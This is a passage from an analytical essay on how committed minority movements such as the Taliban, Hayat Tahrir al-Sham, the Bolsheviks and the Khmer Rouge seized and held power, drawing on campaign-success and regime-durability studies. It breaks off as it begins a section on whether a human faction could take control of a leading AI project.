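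Some Taliban leaders object to parts of this. Haqqani, now interior minister, complained in a 2023 speech about a monopoly on power. Abbas Stanikzai, a deputy foreign minister, called the education ban unjust in January 2025 and left the country. When the government cut off the internet in September 2025, ministers in Kabul had it restored against Akhundzada's wishes, according to the BBC. But these disputes have not split the armed forces. The best-known commander to rebel was a Hazara named Mehdi Mujahid, whom the Taliban killed within months of his revolt in 2022.

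Armed opposition is growing from a low level. Clashes nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and spread from 14 provinces to 28, according to data from the conflict monitor ACLED cited in Eurasia Review's *Afghanistan’s Rising Resistance And The Taliban’s Fragile Grip On Power* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the Taliban. ABNA's *Perlawanan Bersenjata terhadap Taliban Meluas ke Luar Afghanistan Utara* (2026), a summary of an American magazine article, reports that one group briefly captured a district in the mountainous northeast in July. The rebels are divided into more than a dozen groups, including the National Resistance Front under Massoud's son Ahmad and a newer front under Sami Sadat, the general who defended Helmand. Even the Eurasia Review piece accepts that they cannot yet overthrow the government.

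Relations with Pakistan, once the Taliban's main sponsor, have become hostile. Pakistan accuses the Taliban of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that attacks the Pakistani state, much as the former Afghan government accused Pakistan of sheltering the Afghan Taliban. The two countries' forces fought along the border in October 2025, and relations remained poor in 2026. The Taliban have moved closer to India and Central Asia.

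In the 1990s only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognized the Taliban government. In July 2025 Russia became the first country to recognize the current one. Western governments still refuse to, although Ariana News' *EU condemns restrictions on women and girls in Afghanistan* (2026) cites reports that European officials meet the Taliban more often than is widely known, largely because they want to deport Afghan migrants.

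Unlike Ghani's government, the Taliban government does not depend on a foreign army, and its rivals have no known backer that helps them as much as Pakistan once helped the Taliban. If Pakistan decided to arm and shelter those rivals, that would be a more serious threat than anything the rivals have achieved so far.

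## Syria: the Islamic State and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, 2013–2024

The Taliban won, lost and won again with much the same beliefs, whereas in Syria two branches of one jihadist movement started with similar beliefs and then diverged. The Islamic State ruled more brutally than any other rebel group and had lost all its territory by March 2019. Jabhat al-Nusra gave up several of its most extreme positions, became Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) and led the offensive that overthrew the government in December 2024.

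The war grew out of protests in 2011, which President Bashar al-Assad's forces fired on. Army deserters and local volunteers formed the Free Syrian Army (FSA), a loose collection of brigades. Later that year Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who led al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, sent a Syrian named Ahmed al-Sharaa home to start a group, which became al-Nusra. In April 2013 Baghdadi announced that he was merging the two organizations. Al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Mohammed al-Julani, refused and swore loyalty to al-Qaeda's central leadership. Many of his fighters, especially the foreigners, left to join Baghdadi.

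### Why fighters left the Free Syrian Army

In May 2013 a Free Syrian Army (FSA) commander said that more than 3,000 FSA fighters had joined al-Nusra within a few months, according to Long War Journal's *Free Syrian Army fighters defecting to Al Nusrah Front*. *Free Syrian Army Narrative*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, puts the FSA's strength at about 50,000 in 2012. If these rough figures are right, about 6 percent of the FSA joined al-Nusra in those months. The losses were uneven, and some commanders said that whole units had left.

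Money was one reason. The Intercept (2016), drawing on interviews with Syrians, reported that in some areas 90 percent of people had no work, and young men joined whichever faction would pay them or let them rob travellers. The FSA was often a poor employer. In Syria Direct's *Former FSA fighter recounts why he left*, a former fighter complained that larger groups kept money meant for smaller ones, and that donors could take back a brigade's weapons if it didn't serve their aims. Both brigades he served in broke up after their leaders quarrelled. Al-Nusra had started with money from Baghdadi's organization, and the Islamic State later had income from oil wells and taxes.

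Discipline and the prospect of winning also mattered. Good Authority's *Why are fighters leaving the Free Syrian Army?* (2014) reports interviews with 50 men who had quit the FSA and moved to Turkey. About half thought victory was impossible, and nearly half named poor discipline as an important reason for leaving. One man still fighting was considering joining al-Nusra because the Islamists' commanders stayed with their men, while senior FSA commanders lived in Turkey. But only a small fraction of those who left the FSA joined the jihadists, and more returned to civilian life.

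The same researchers also interviewed 50 members of al-Nusra and Ahrar al-Sham, a less extreme Islamist group. Mironova, Mrie and Whitt compared their answers with those of FSA fighters:

| | FSA | Islamist groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting for revenge on Assad's forces | 79% | 79% |
| Fighting to defeat the government | 69% | 90% |
| Fighting to defend their community | 71% | 84% |
| More religious since they began fighting | 37% | 74% |
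| Religion very important in their life | 43% | 96% |

Only a quarter of the Islamists interviewed said their main reason was to fight for Islam and an Islamic state. Many had chosen their group because it had better equipment and training, cared for the wounded and paid the families of the dead. This suggests that membership made many of them more religious, though men who were already devout might have become more so in any group. An informal Islamic court had to approve the interviews, which may have affected the answers. The sample was not random and included no Islamic State fighters.

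Tens of thousands of foreigners travelled to Syria and Iraq, most of them to join the Islamic State. Mironova and colleagues describe foreign recruits as more interested than local ones in religious fulfilment and building an Islamic state. The foreigners had few ties to local families or rival brigades, so they were useful for unpopular tasks.

### Does this show that extremity helps?

Interviews like these support Walter's claim that people without extreme beliefs will join an extreme group for practical reasons. They are weaker evidence for Walter's other claim, that extreme ideology made the group effective. The survey grouped al-Nusra with Ahrar al-Sham, so it can't show whether the more extreme group had any advantage.

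Walter's own evidence for Syria has the same difficulty. By her count, about 70 percent of the major militant groups there in 2016 were Salafi jihadist. But her count doesn't weight groups by size, and in Iraq, where the Islamic State began, the share was only 35 percent. She argues that the Islamic State and al-Nusra were preferred to Ahrar al-Sham because they organized earlier and could draw on al-Qaeda's existing network of donors and volunteers. But elsewhere in the article she calls al-Nusra a latecomer, formed ten months after the uprising began. A group that inherits such a network may do well because of it, regardless of the group's beliefs.

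Vera Mironova, one of the researchers who ran the survey, later wrote a book based on more than 600 interviews and the personnel policies of 40 armed groups. According to START's summary, extreme Islamist groups attracted fighters through better organization, better care and less corruption, and used ideology to control them once they had joined.

Joyce and Fortna, in *Extremism and Terrorism* (2024), object to Walter's definition of extremism as distance from majority opinion. They instead measure a group's distance from the political status quo, because in a polarized country a group far from the status quo may be close to what much of the population wants. By that standard, a democrat who wants to dismantle a dictatorship can be an extremist, so using their definition would change the question as well as the measurement.

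### How the Islamic State lost everything

The Islamic State made enemies among less extreme rebels early and lost its first large contest with them, at least in the northwest. The Institute for the Study of War's *Al-Qaeda Shows its True Colors in Syria* (2013) records that Islamic State members killed Kamal Hamami, an FSA commander in Latakia, in July 2013. In January 2014 a range of rebel groups, including Islamists, attacked the Islamic State and soon drove it out of Idlib province and much of the countryside around Aleppo.

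The Islamic State recovered because the Iraqi army collapsed. In June 2014 perhaps 1,500 of its fighters attacked Mosul, Iraq's second city, and a far larger garrison fled and left its weapons behind. Baghdadi then declared himself caliph, the ruler to whom all Muslims owed obedience. At its height his state covered about a third of Syria and a larger share of Iraq. The declaration attracted foreign volunteers, but it also meant that every other Muslim government and armed group had to submit or become an enemy.

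In August 2014 the Islamic State attacked the Kurds of northern Iraq and massacred and enslaved Yazidis, a religious minority. The United States began bombing the group, which responded by beheading American hostages on video. By 2016 it was fighting Iraq, Iranian-backed militias, Assad, Russia, Turkey, the Kurds, other rebels and an American-led coalition of more than 60 countries. Several of these enemies hated each other, and a less ambitious group might have exploited that.

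The Islamic State lost more than a thousand fighters in its four-month siege of Kobani, a Kurdish town on the Turkish border, before withdrawing in January 2015. American officials at first said the town had little strategic value. But television crews were watching from Turkey, and the Islamic State kept sending men into a small area under constant air attack. It didn't always accept such losses. In October 2016 it gave up Dabiq, a small Syrian town, with little resistance, although its propaganda had promised a final battle there between Muslims and their enemies.

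Its fighters' commitment made the Islamic State hard to defeat. Around 100,000 Iraqi troops and allied fighters needed nine months to retake Mosul from several thousand defenders. A Kurdish-led force took Raqqa, the Islamic State's main Syrian city, in October 2017, and Baghouz, the last village it held, in March 2019.

Communist rebels in the Cold War had a similar problem. In *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2025) found that these rebels' disciplined organizations fought longer and bloodier wars than other rebels but won no more often. They suggest that a movement which threatens the whole social order gives its enemies a reason to fight harder. Kalyvas had already compared communist and jihadist rebels in *Jihadi Rebels in Civil War*, which describes jihadist groups as revolutionaries organized around a small vanguard. The Islamic State's enemies mobilized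 on an extraordinary scale, the sort of disadvantage that Krcmaric thought Walter's account should subtract.

### From al-Nusra to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham

Al-Nusra was not moderate in its early years. In June 2015 its fighters shot at least 20 villagers in Idlib from the Druze, another religious minority. But it cooperated with other rebels more than the Islamic State did, and it did not carry out attacks in the West, although it claimed suicide bombings in Lebanon.

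Al-Sharaa announced his break with al-Qaeda in July 2016 and founded HTS in January 2017 by merging his group with several others. Walter notes that one motive was to avoid American air strikes. The United States still designated HTS a terrorist organization in 2018.

HTS then defeated its rivals in Idlib one at a time, and this violence against other rebels was at least as important to its rise as anything it did against Assad. It took the provincial capital and the main border crossing to Turkey from Ahrar al-Sham in July 2017, and most of the remaining rebel territory in the area by January 2019. In 2020 it crushed a group formed by hardliners who had objected to the break with al-Qaeda.

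In late 2017 HTS set up a civil administration, the Salvation Government, staffed partly by technocrats, which ran courts, schools and services for a population that reached about three million, and collected taxes and customs duties. HTS gradually withdrew its morality police, returned some property to Christians and let women attend university. It still jailed and tortured critics, and in 2024 thousands of people in Idlib demonstrated against its leader, al-Sharaa.

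Walter expects extremism to benefit a faction when many factions compete for the same recruits. Once HTS had removed its competitors, a fighter who thought al-Sharaa was compromising too much had no better group to join, so moderation became less risky. That fits her theory fairly well, although al-Sharaa broke with al-Qaeda before the rivals were gone.

HTS also needed outside protection. Assad's army was advancing into Idlib in early 2020 when Turkey sent thousands of troops and agreed a ceasefire with Russia. Turkey would have found it much harder to protect a group that was planning attacks in Europe.

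### The fall of Assad in twelve days

On 27 November 2024 HTS and its allies attacked west of Aleppo. The allies included the Syrian National Army, a Turkish-funded force with many former FSA members. Estimates of HTS's own strength ranged from about 10,000 to 30,000 fighters, at most about 1.5 for every thousand people in Syria. The factions ran the joint operation through a single command. Arab Center Washington DC's *Deciphering the Quick Collapse of the Assad Regime* credits HTS with organizing the operation and calls it the most disciplined of the armed groups.

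The rebels took Aleppo within four days, according to RUSI's *The Fall of Bashar al-Assad and Syria’s Unfinished Business*. Larger and better-supplied rebel forces had never managed this, as New Lines' *The Backstory Behind the Fall of Aleppo* (2024) points out. Hama fell on 5 December, and Homs two days later. Assad fled to Moscow, and rebels entered Damascus on 8 December. Most of the first rebels to reach Damascus came from the south and did not belong to HTS.

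Assad had survived earlier defeats because Russia, Iran and Hezbollah fought for him. The National's *How did the Syrian army collapse so rapidly?* (2024) describes all three as almost entirely absent in 2024. Al Majalla's *Why Assad’s regime is collapsing so quickly* (2024) reports that all three had people at the front and took early casualties. The accounts could both be right if these forces were too few to save him. Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership that autumn, and Russia needed its aircraft and soldiers in Ukraine.

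Surprise was not the main reason either. Al Majalla reports that HTS's plans had been known since mid-October, when Turkey tried to stop the attack and Russia bombed heavily for days. The article, as reprinted by LCRS Politica, also argues that Russia's eight years of rebuilding the Syrian army had done little to help it fight under pressure.

Assad's soldiers had little reason to fight. Many young men had avoided conscription, and underpaid soldiers reportedly looted to survive, according to Cebu Daily News' *Syria's Assad*. On 4 December 2024 Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half, but the currency had lost so much value that the raise barely mattered. HTS offered an amnesty to men who left their posts and promised to protect minorities. Leaders of Salamiyah, a town with many Ismaili Shia, let the rebels in by agreement. As in Afghanistan in 2021, each retreat gave the next unit less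 reason to stay.

Dzulhisham (2024), in *Explaining the Collapse of Syria's Assad Regime*, blames weaknesses on Assad's side, namely a fragile state, his fragmented authority and his allies' failure to act. Just Security also gives weight to the rebels' development and patient planning. Assad's weakness explains why almost any determined attack might have succeeded in late 2024, and the rapid advance of the southern rebels supports this. HTS's organization explains why HTS, rather than another group, began the attack and then controlled the capital. The Syrian National Army had Turkish money and plenty of men, but its factions had spent years looting and fighting each other.

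### Had Hayat Tahrir al-Sham really changed?

One interpretation is that Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's committed core won because it moderated, with al-Sharaa keeping the discipline of a jihadist group but dropping the aims that had united the world against the Islamic State. Another is that the moderation was a tactic and the core's aims never changed. Both could be true, since insincere moderation would have reassured Turkey and Syria's frightened minorities just as well, as long as they believed it.

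Al-Sharaa's government has a mixed record. In March 2025 he signed a temporary constitution that made Islamic jurisprudence the main source of law and gave the president wide powers for a five-year transition. The 23-member cabinet he appointed that month included a Christian woman, a Druze and an Alawite, but his old associates kept defence, the interior and foreign affairs. In October local committees chose members for two thirds of the seats in a new parliament, and the president was to appoint the rest.

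The worst violence began on the coast in March 2025, when gunmen loyal to Assad attacked the new security forces. The security forces, allied factions and armed civilians then killed Alawites, members of the minority to which Assad belongs. A UN commission of inquiry estimated that about 1,400 people died, mostly civilians. It found no evidence that the government had planned the killings. The killers included men from HTS and from Turkish-backed factions that had never belonged to al-Qaeda, so factions with a less extreme past were not necessarily more restrained. A trial of suspects from both sides opened that November.

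In July 2025 the government sent troops to Suwayda, a mainly Druze province in the south, to stop fighting between Druze and Bedouin. Some of the troops executed Druze civilians, and Druze fighters killed Bedouin civilians. More than a thousand people died. The troops withdrew after Israel bombed Damascus, and Druze militias kept control of most of the province.

These massacres are evidence against the claim that HTS had made minorities safe. They are weaker evidence of a hidden plan, because the new government had absorbed dozens of militias in a few months and may not have controlled them. But al-Sharaa chose to send forces like these into Suwayda four months after the killings on the coast, when he knew what they might do.

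Al-Sharaa's appointments are better evidence of how he holds power than of his religious views. In May 2026 he replaced two ministers and four governors. All six newcomers had military or security backgrounds and came from the Salvation Government or his inner circle, according to Syria Direct's *Al-Sharaa’s shakeup* (2026). The Media Line's *Syrian President al-Sharaa Reshuffles Government, Dismisses Brother and Information Minister* (2026) reports that he also removed his brother, whose appointment as secretary-general of the presidency had drawn public criticism. Syria Direct found growing discontent, but mostly about prices and living standards.

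Al-Sharaa's foreign policy has been very different from Baghdadi's. He visited the White House in November 2025, and his government joined the coalition against the Islamic State. Lister (2026), in *Syria Weekly*, records that he attended the UN climate conference a year later. In January 2026 his forces took much of the northeast from the Kurdish-led force that had captured Raqqa. That force then agreed to join the national army. Lister also reports that Ilham Ahmed, a senior Kurdish politician, was appointed to parliament in November 2026, in the same week as a deadly Islamic State attack in the northeastern province of Hasakeh.

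Al-Sharaa still needs foreign investment and recognition, so he would have reason to act moderately even if his beliefs had not changed. He has made large concessions to foreign governments and some to minorities, but few that would let Syrians remove him from power.

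## How often such movements win, and how long they last

The five questions about size, organization, rivals, helpers and violence have these answers for seven movements that took over a state:

| Movement | Size beforehand | Organization | Majority and rivals | Who helped or gave way | What violence achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | about 2 members per 1,000 people; a quarter of the vote | fairly loose party, strict only later | peasants took the land and stayed home; other socialists split | garrison would not defend the government | took the capital; then won a civil war |
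| China, 1949 | about 8 members per 1,000 | party cells and a party-run army | many peasants gained land; Kuomintang commanders quarrelled | Japan weakened the government; Soviet occupation gave access to weapons | conquered the country; then destroyed the landlords |
| Italy, 1922 | about 35 of 535 seats | local armed squads | Socialists split; Liberals and Catholics joined the cabinet | landowners, officials and the king | wrecked Socialist councils; then intimidated voters |
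| Germany, 1933 | about 13 members per 1,000; a third of the vote | open mass party with a private army | left divided; moderates gave in | conservatives and the president; army stood aside | uncertain before office; then crushed all opposition |
| Iran, 1979 | inner core unknown; vast following for Khomeini | clerical network, then committees and Guards | allies helped to defeat one another | army declared itself neutral | finished off the monarchy; then removed the allies |
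| Afghanistan, 2021 | about 1.5 full-time fighters per 1,000 | local commanders under a religious leader | most people had no sympathy, but few would die for the government | Pakistan; the American withdrawal | made surrender the safer choice; then put down small revolts |
| Syria, 2024 | at most 1.5 fighters per 1,000 | disciplined force with its own administration | Assad's army dissolved; other rebels were divided | Turkey; Assad's allies did too little | beat rival rebels, then Assad; massacres followed |

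### What the winners had in common

The army didn't stop the movement in any of these countries. This is almost true by definition, since a movement that the army stops doesn't take power. It therefore matters whether anyone could have seen the army's weakness beforehand. Years of war had worn down the armies in Russia and China, and Afghan and Syrian soldiers lacked pay or supplies. But the Shah's army looked sound until the crowds exhausted it, and the Italian and German armies could probably have won if the king and the president had used them.

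All seven movements also faced divided rivals. Such division probably helps a movement but isn't enough for it to win, since many movements that failed had divided rivals too. In the autumn of 1923, for example, the German government's supporters quarrelled constantly, yet it defeated both a Communist and a Nazi rising.

Armed organization is a better way to tell the winners from the losers. Six of the seven winning movements had an armed force when they took power, and Iran's built one within months. Indonesia's Communists, who lost, had three million members but almost no weapons. But the Lapua rebels in Finland had weapons and also lost.

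These movements were not consistently small or secret. The Nazis were the largest party in Germany, Khomeini was the most popular man in Iran, and both the Fascists and the Nazis recruited openly. Several movements hid or softened their most extreme aims. Khomeini stopped talking about clerical rule, Mussolini dropped his opposition to the monarchy a few weeks before the march on Rome, and HTS broke with al-Qaeda. The Bolsheviks campaigned for peace, land and soviet power, and did not mention a one-party state.

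### Counting the losers too

Estimating how often such movements win requires counting the ones that failed as well. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, does this for terrorist groups. It lists 648 that existed between 1968 and 2006, of which 268 had ended by 2006, according to Jones and Libicki's summary of the study. Of those 268, 43 percent had joined the political process, 40 percent ended because police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members, 10 percent won, and 7 percent were ended by military force.

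That makes about 27 victories, or 4 percent of all 648 groups, though some groups still active in 2006 could have won later. Religious groups did worse but lasted longer. In testimony to Congress, Jones (2008) attributed the end of religious groups to policing in 73 percent of cases, military force in 16 percent and politics in 11 percent, which leaves none that won. But only 32 percent of religious groups had ended, compared with 62 percent of all groups if splintering counts as ending.

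The count ended before the Taliban returned to power and HTS won, so the true rate of victory for religious groups is not zero. Still, a religious group that took up terrorism was much more likely to survive for a long time than to win.

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms used a stricter measure of success, whether groups got the policies they demanded. The 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001 had achieved three of the 42 stated objectives he identified, or 7 percent. Hezbollah achieved two by driving foreign peacekeepers and later Israel out of Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers achieved the third by gaining control of territory in Sri Lanka. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed.

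Abrahms thinks attacks on civilians convince the other side that the attackers want to destroy it, so it sees no point in making concessions. His sample is small and includes only groups that the State Department listed because they threatened Americans. His finding is also about forcing a government to change its policy, and a movement that wants to replace the government may not need concessions. HTS, which the United States added to the same list after his study, overthrew Assad without getting any concessions from him.

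### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They included only campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

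Their main explanation is size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants and the average violent one about 50,000, because many more people can join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla band. Large, varied crowds are also more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the soldiers sent against them. If this is right, a movement that is ready to use violence loses most of its potential members, and the extra determination of those who remain does not usually make up for the loss.

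The 26 percent figure for violent campaigns is consistent with the much lower 4 percent for terrorist groups, because RAND's list includes tiny groups that the police broke up early, while the other dataset includes a violent campaign only after it has grown into something like a war. The lower figure is therefore a better estimate of a small sect's chances.

People might also have chosen nonviolence where the government was already weak or reluctant to shoot, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan checked for this using measures such as the regime's power and use of repression, and nonviolence still had an advantage. But these measures can't capture everything protesters know about their own police.

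### The 3.5 percent rule

In 2013 Chenoweth noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. This became known as the "3.5 percent rule". The people counted were marching or striking in public, usually with many more sympathizers at home, so the rule doesn't show that a small minority is enough. In a country of 80 million, 3.5 percent is 2.8 million people. By contrast, the Taliban and HTS took their capitals with about 0.15 percent of the population under arms.

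In a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, Chenoweth revised the rule and identified two exceptions, a revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011. More than 6 percent of Bahrain's people took part, but Saudi Arabia and its neighbours sent forces to support the monarchy. Chenoweth also stressed that most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 percent, and that the figure described past campaigns and did not guarantee that future ones would win. A huge turnout may be a sign that a government has already lost most of its support, so organizers who produced the turnout without that loss might not win.

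Success has also become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell even further, to about 8 percent, so violence had not become the better choice for rebels. The last campaigns of the 2010s had had little time to succeed, however. Chenoweth suggested that governments had learned to divide and outlast protesters, and that movements had become smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a government than strikes.

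### Why these figures don't measure fanaticism

None of these datasets records how dogmatic or hateful a movement's members were. Nationalists who would accept elections might wage a violent campaign, while some nonviolent protesters want a theocracy. RAND's religious category comes closest, but it leaves out Nazis and communists and includes believers with limited aims. Balcells and Kalyvas's finding that communist rebels won no more often than other rebels is probably more relevant, though it too relies on classifying groups by doctrine rather than by how their members think.

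The datasets also record whether the old government fell, not which of its opponents took over. Chenoweth and Stephan count Iran in 1979 as a nonviolent success. That is defensible in a study of how the Shah lost, since most of the protesters were unarmed, but it leaves out the later struggle in which Khomeini's followers defeated their allies. A committed minority could do badly as a rebel force and still win the power struggle after a revolution led by others, and nobody seems to have counted how often that happens.

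### How long revolutionary regimes last

There is better evidence about holding power. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) covers authoritarian regimes that existed between 1900 and 2015. It defines revolutionary regimes as those in which a violent movement from below overthrew a collapsing state and then tried to remake society by force. This definition excludes military coups, as well as uprisings that leave the old army and social order in place.

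Twenty regimes qualify as revolutionary, including two that fell too soon to enter the main set of 355 autocracies. Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and other autocracies about 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) reports that 71 percent of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of the rest.

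In a model that accounts for income, growth, population and oil, a revolutionary regime's risk of breaking down at any given time was about a quarter of another autocracy's. Lachapelle and colleagues also found a difference when they compared regimes only with others in the same country, so it is not simply due to revolutionary regimes arising in places where all kinds of dictatorship last.

There were only twenty such regimes, however, and some lasted so long that they dominate the average. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the longest-lived ones: Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam. The estimated risk was still only a little over half that of other autocracies, after accounting for whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single strongman ruled, but the result was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

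Adjusting for regime type may be too harsh a test. Revolutions tend to produce party regimes, which last longer, so the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Without it, the result held when they excluded six long-lived regimes. Revolutionary regimes therefore do seem to last longer, but "nearly three times as long" is less certain than it sounds.

The list excludes Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy because Hitler and Mussolini took office legally, with help from officials, while the state was still working. The most fanatical regimes did not all last:

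| Regime | Years in power | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1917–1991 | 74 | reform, economic crisis and the departure of its republics |
| Communist China, since 1949 | 77 | still in power |
| Islamic Republic of Iran, since 1979 | 47 | still in power |
| Fascist Italy, 1922–1943 | 21 | the king dismissed Mussolini after the Allies landed in Sicily |
| Nazi Germany, 1933–1945 | 12 | Allied conquest |
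| First Taliban government, 1996–2001 | 5 | American bombing and Afghan ground forces |
| Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | under 4 | Vietnamese invasion |

Mexico shows that revolutionary movements are not always fanatical. Its revolutionaries shared no clear ideology and compromised when it suited them, yet their regime lasted 85 years by Levitsky and Way's count, longer than any other on the list.

### From radical policy to a strong regime

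Most revolutionary governments start out weak, because the old army and police have dissolved and the new ones barely exist. Yet they often provoke revolts and invasions by seizing property, attacking established religion or trying to export their revolution, when a cautious government would reassure investors and neighbours. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war.

Levitsky and Way argue that a regime that survives such a war comes out stronger in three ways:

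- The leaders stay together, because leaving the party during a fight for survival looks like treason. Trotsky despised Stalin but pledged loyalty to the leadership that had pushed him aside.
- The new army and police are large, and party members command them. Stalin purged 90 percent of the top officers in 1937–38 without provoking a coup. Of the twenty regimes, the military overthrew only two, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau.
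- War gives the government a reason and the means to destroy other parties, landowners, churches and anyone else who could organize opposition.

In the Democracy Paradox interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way attributed the strength of revolutionary regimes to their "reckless behavior in creating enemies".

The Russian case supports this well. The Bolsheviks argued openly among themselves in 1917 but had banned factions by 1921, after three years of civil war. Iran's Revolutionary Guards likewise became a large force during the war with Iraq. Revolutionaries in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau soon moderated their policies, and their regimes had more coups and splits. But Algeria's regime has survived for over sixty years and Guinea-Bissau's lasted 25, so regimes that moderated could still last for decades.

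Other tests of the chain give mixed results. As the argument predicts, revolutionary regimes had about 43 percent less risk of a coup attempt than other autocracies. Lachapelle and colleagues also tested whether revolution enlarged armies, by comparing six countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had no revolution. Cuba's army became much larger than the average for its comparison countries, and Rwanda's became slightly larger. Nicaragua's was about the same, and those of Iran, China and Cambodia were smaller, although the averages for China and Cambodia were a poor match even before the revolution. War did not reliably produce unusually large armies, though an army's size is a poor measure of its loyalty.

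Studying only the winners can also exaggerate how much war unites a regime. Suppose ten revolutionary regimes go to war, five of them already united, and only those five survive. All the survivors will be united, even though the war united none of them. The order of events in Russia suggests that war did change the party. In China and Vietnam, the party fought for decades before it governed, so it is much harder to tell whether war united the party or the party survived because it was already united.

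### The Khmer Rouge

Four of the twenty regimes lost their wars within about five years: the socialist governments of Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, the first Taliban government, and the Khmer Rouge, which was the most extreme of the four.

The Khmer Rouge were a small communist guerrilla force until 1970, when a coup removed Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk. Sihanouk then urged peasants to join the guerrillas. North Vietnamese troops did much of the early fighting, and American bombing helped the Khmer Rouge recruit. They captured the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975.

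The Khmer Rouge's leader, Pol Pot, wanted to create a communist farming society at once. Within days of taking power, his soldiers had driven residents out of the cities, including hospital patients. The regime abolished money, markets and religious practice and forced people to work on collective farms. By January 1979, between 1.5 and 2 million people had died of execution, hunger, overwork or disease, about a fifth or more of the population.

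The Khmer Rouge also attacked Vietnam, a former ally with a far larger and more experienced army. From 1977 its troops crossed the border and massacred villagers. In 1978 the leadership killed a great many of its own officials in eastern Cambodia, whom it suspected of helping Vietnam. Vietnam invaded that December and took Phnom Penh in about two weeks.

The Khmer Rouge fell in a war with Vietnam that should have strengthened their regime. China backed them, but it attacked northern Vietnam in February 1979, too late to save them. Levitsky and Way suggest that radical governments are most likely to fall early in small countries exposed to invasion, though they admit that four cases are too few to be confident. Cuba was also small and close to a hostile superpower, but it had Soviet protection.

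The theory explains the purges less well. Levitsky and Way treat a leader's ability to kill his colleagues without causing a split as a sign of unity, and note that Ieng Sary, a former Khmer Rouge foreign minister, later admitted that the leadership had invented the conspiracies. But some officers escaped the purges by fleeing to Vietnam, which invaded and put them in charge of the next government. One of them, Hun Sen, was prime minister for 38 years.

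The Khmer Rouge lost power because, like the Taliban in 2001, they had provoked an enemy too strong for them. They did not lack commitment, since those who remained fought on from the Thai border until the late 1990s.

### How the advantages fade

A revolution's effects wear off unevenly. In Levitsky and Way's account, unity among the leaders fades first, as the founders die and ambition replaces belief. Younger officers are also less willing to shoot large crowds, because they have less experience of war and less faith in the cause. Surveillance and party control of the army can last much longer. In the late 1980s, Soviet leaders struggled to get their forces to suppress protests, although the secret police still had informers throughout the country.

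Iran's security forces were still willing to shoot almost 47 years after the revolution. They killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. Decades of conflict with the United States and Israel may have preserved the sense of siege that faded in Moscow.

### Do fanatics lose in the long run?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons to expect fanatical movements to fail. Fanatics make poor allies because they regard moderates and other fanatics as enemies. They make bad decisions because they reject evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Capable people also flee from them.

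The cases support the first reason most clearly, but only after fanatics have become powerful. Khomeini's followers and the early Fascists were good at attracting partners and discarded them later. The Islamic State fought nearly everyone at once and lost all its territory. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union, his partner in dividing Poland, while still at war with Britain, then declared war on the United States.

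Dogma led to terrible decisions, but these often hurt the population more than the rulers. Mao's Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialize the countryside rapidly, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, yet the party kept power. By 1982 Iran had recovered most of the land Iraq had seized, but Khomeini chose to invade Iraq. The war continued for six more years, and his government survived. Dogmatic errors brought regimes down mainly when they provoked a stronger foreign army.

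The Islamic State's siege of Kobani is a better example of a dogmatic error than the essay's example of Dabiq, which the group barely defended. Fanatical governments can also be practical when their survival depends on it, and the essay mentions two examples, the Nazi V-2 rocket and the Soviet atomic bomb.

Of the suggested causes of defeat, emigration has the weakest evidence. Nazi Germany lost many of its best physicists, and several helped to build the American atomic bomb, but Germany surrendered before the first test. Emigration may help the rulers, because people who leave cannot rebel. More than a million Cubans have emigrated since 1959, many of them opponents of the government, and the Communist Party still rules.

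A regime can also outlast its own fanaticism. China since 1949 counts as one regime in the figures on durability, because the same party has ruled throughout. But after Mao died in 1976, his successors stopped the mass campaigns and brought back private business and foreign investment, and most of the party's time in power has come since his death.

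## Whether a committed faction could take control of advanced AI

No group has yet used a leading AI project to take over a country. The evidence on whether a committed faction could do so comes from a fight for control of OpenAI in 2023, a Japanese sect's failed attempt to make biological weapons, and arguments about AI that could replace soldiers and officials.

### Who directs a leading project

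| Group | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | decide what the company trains, whom it hires and who may use unreleased models | the board can dismiss them, and staff can leave |
| Directors | appoint and dismiss the chief executive | the company still needs staff and money |
| Investors | offer or refuse new money | they often have few votes |
| Key staff | leave, or refuse to do the work | they may lose valuable shares |
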